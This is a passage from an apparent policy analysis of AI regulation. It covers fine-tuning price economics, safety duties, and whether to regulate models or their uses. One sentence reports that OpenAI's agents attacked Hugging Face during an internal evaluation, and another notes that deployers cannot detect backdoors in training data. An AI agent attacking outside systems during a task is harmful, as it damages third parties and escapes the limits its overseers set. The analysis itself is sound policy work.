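| Developer's price for fine-tuning | −89% | +95% |
| Price customers pay | −5% | −0.1% |
| Benefit to customers | −6% | +11% |
| Developer's profit | −3% | +5% |
| Each deployer's profit | +13% | −10% |

Deployers end up better off here when they have to compete harder on price. They buy less fine-tuning, and the developer cuts its price steeply to win back some of that business. Customers pay less but get a worse product.

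When competition on quality is stronger, deployers fine-tune more and the developer charges almost twice as much for it. A regulator could therefore improve legal assistants by strengthening this competition, but the companies that build them would pay for the improvement.

A safety duty could shift costs in the same way. A duty to write one set of documents adds a fixed cost, which in this model would reduce the developer's profit without changing its prices. A duty to check every fine-tuning job would raise $c_F$ and therefore the price of fine-tuning. Customers and the developer would lose, and so would deployers unless $c_F$ was already high. The model leaves out the harm that such checks might prevent, so this result is a reason to keep their cost low but only a weak argument against requiring them.

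Qian and colleagues also suggest subsidising computing in fields like healthcare, where preparing data is expensive, but this contradicts their finding about when subsidies pay off.

### Models or uses?

Lawmakers can regulate the model itself, whoever uses it, or they can regulate particular uses, whichever model is behind them.

Regulating models takes advantage of how few developers there are. A unit of 36 people can question a dozen developers but not the thousands of companies that build on their models, and one repair to a base model can reach many products. Deployers also can't find a backdoor in training data they have never seen. Some harm occurs before there is any deployer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a law that covered only commercial uses would not have applied.

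The case for regulating uses is that most harm depends on context. The same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, but only the ranking needs a check for discrimination. Training computation is also a poor guide to which models affect people's lives. By the estimate above, training the one-billion-weight version of Lang1, the New York hospital model, took about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than a twentieth of the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. Yet its predictions about readmission or insurance could affect a patient's care. Rules for uses can also build on existing medical and employment law, and they still work when the developer is abroad or has given the weights away.

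But inspecting each use separately can miss shared failures. Twenty employers could each pass an audit while one model led all of them to reject the same people. To notice that, a regulator would need to know which model each employer uses.

Each duty should go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Developers should test for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and tell customers about known faults. Deployers should check that a tool suits its job, and check again after every update. The EU's rules come closest to this division, but the EU will not start enforcing most of its rules for high-risk uses until at least December 2027. The Californian and New York laws barely cover such uses. Until then, an applicant whom a screening model wrongly rejects will have to rely mainly on local rules and on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.
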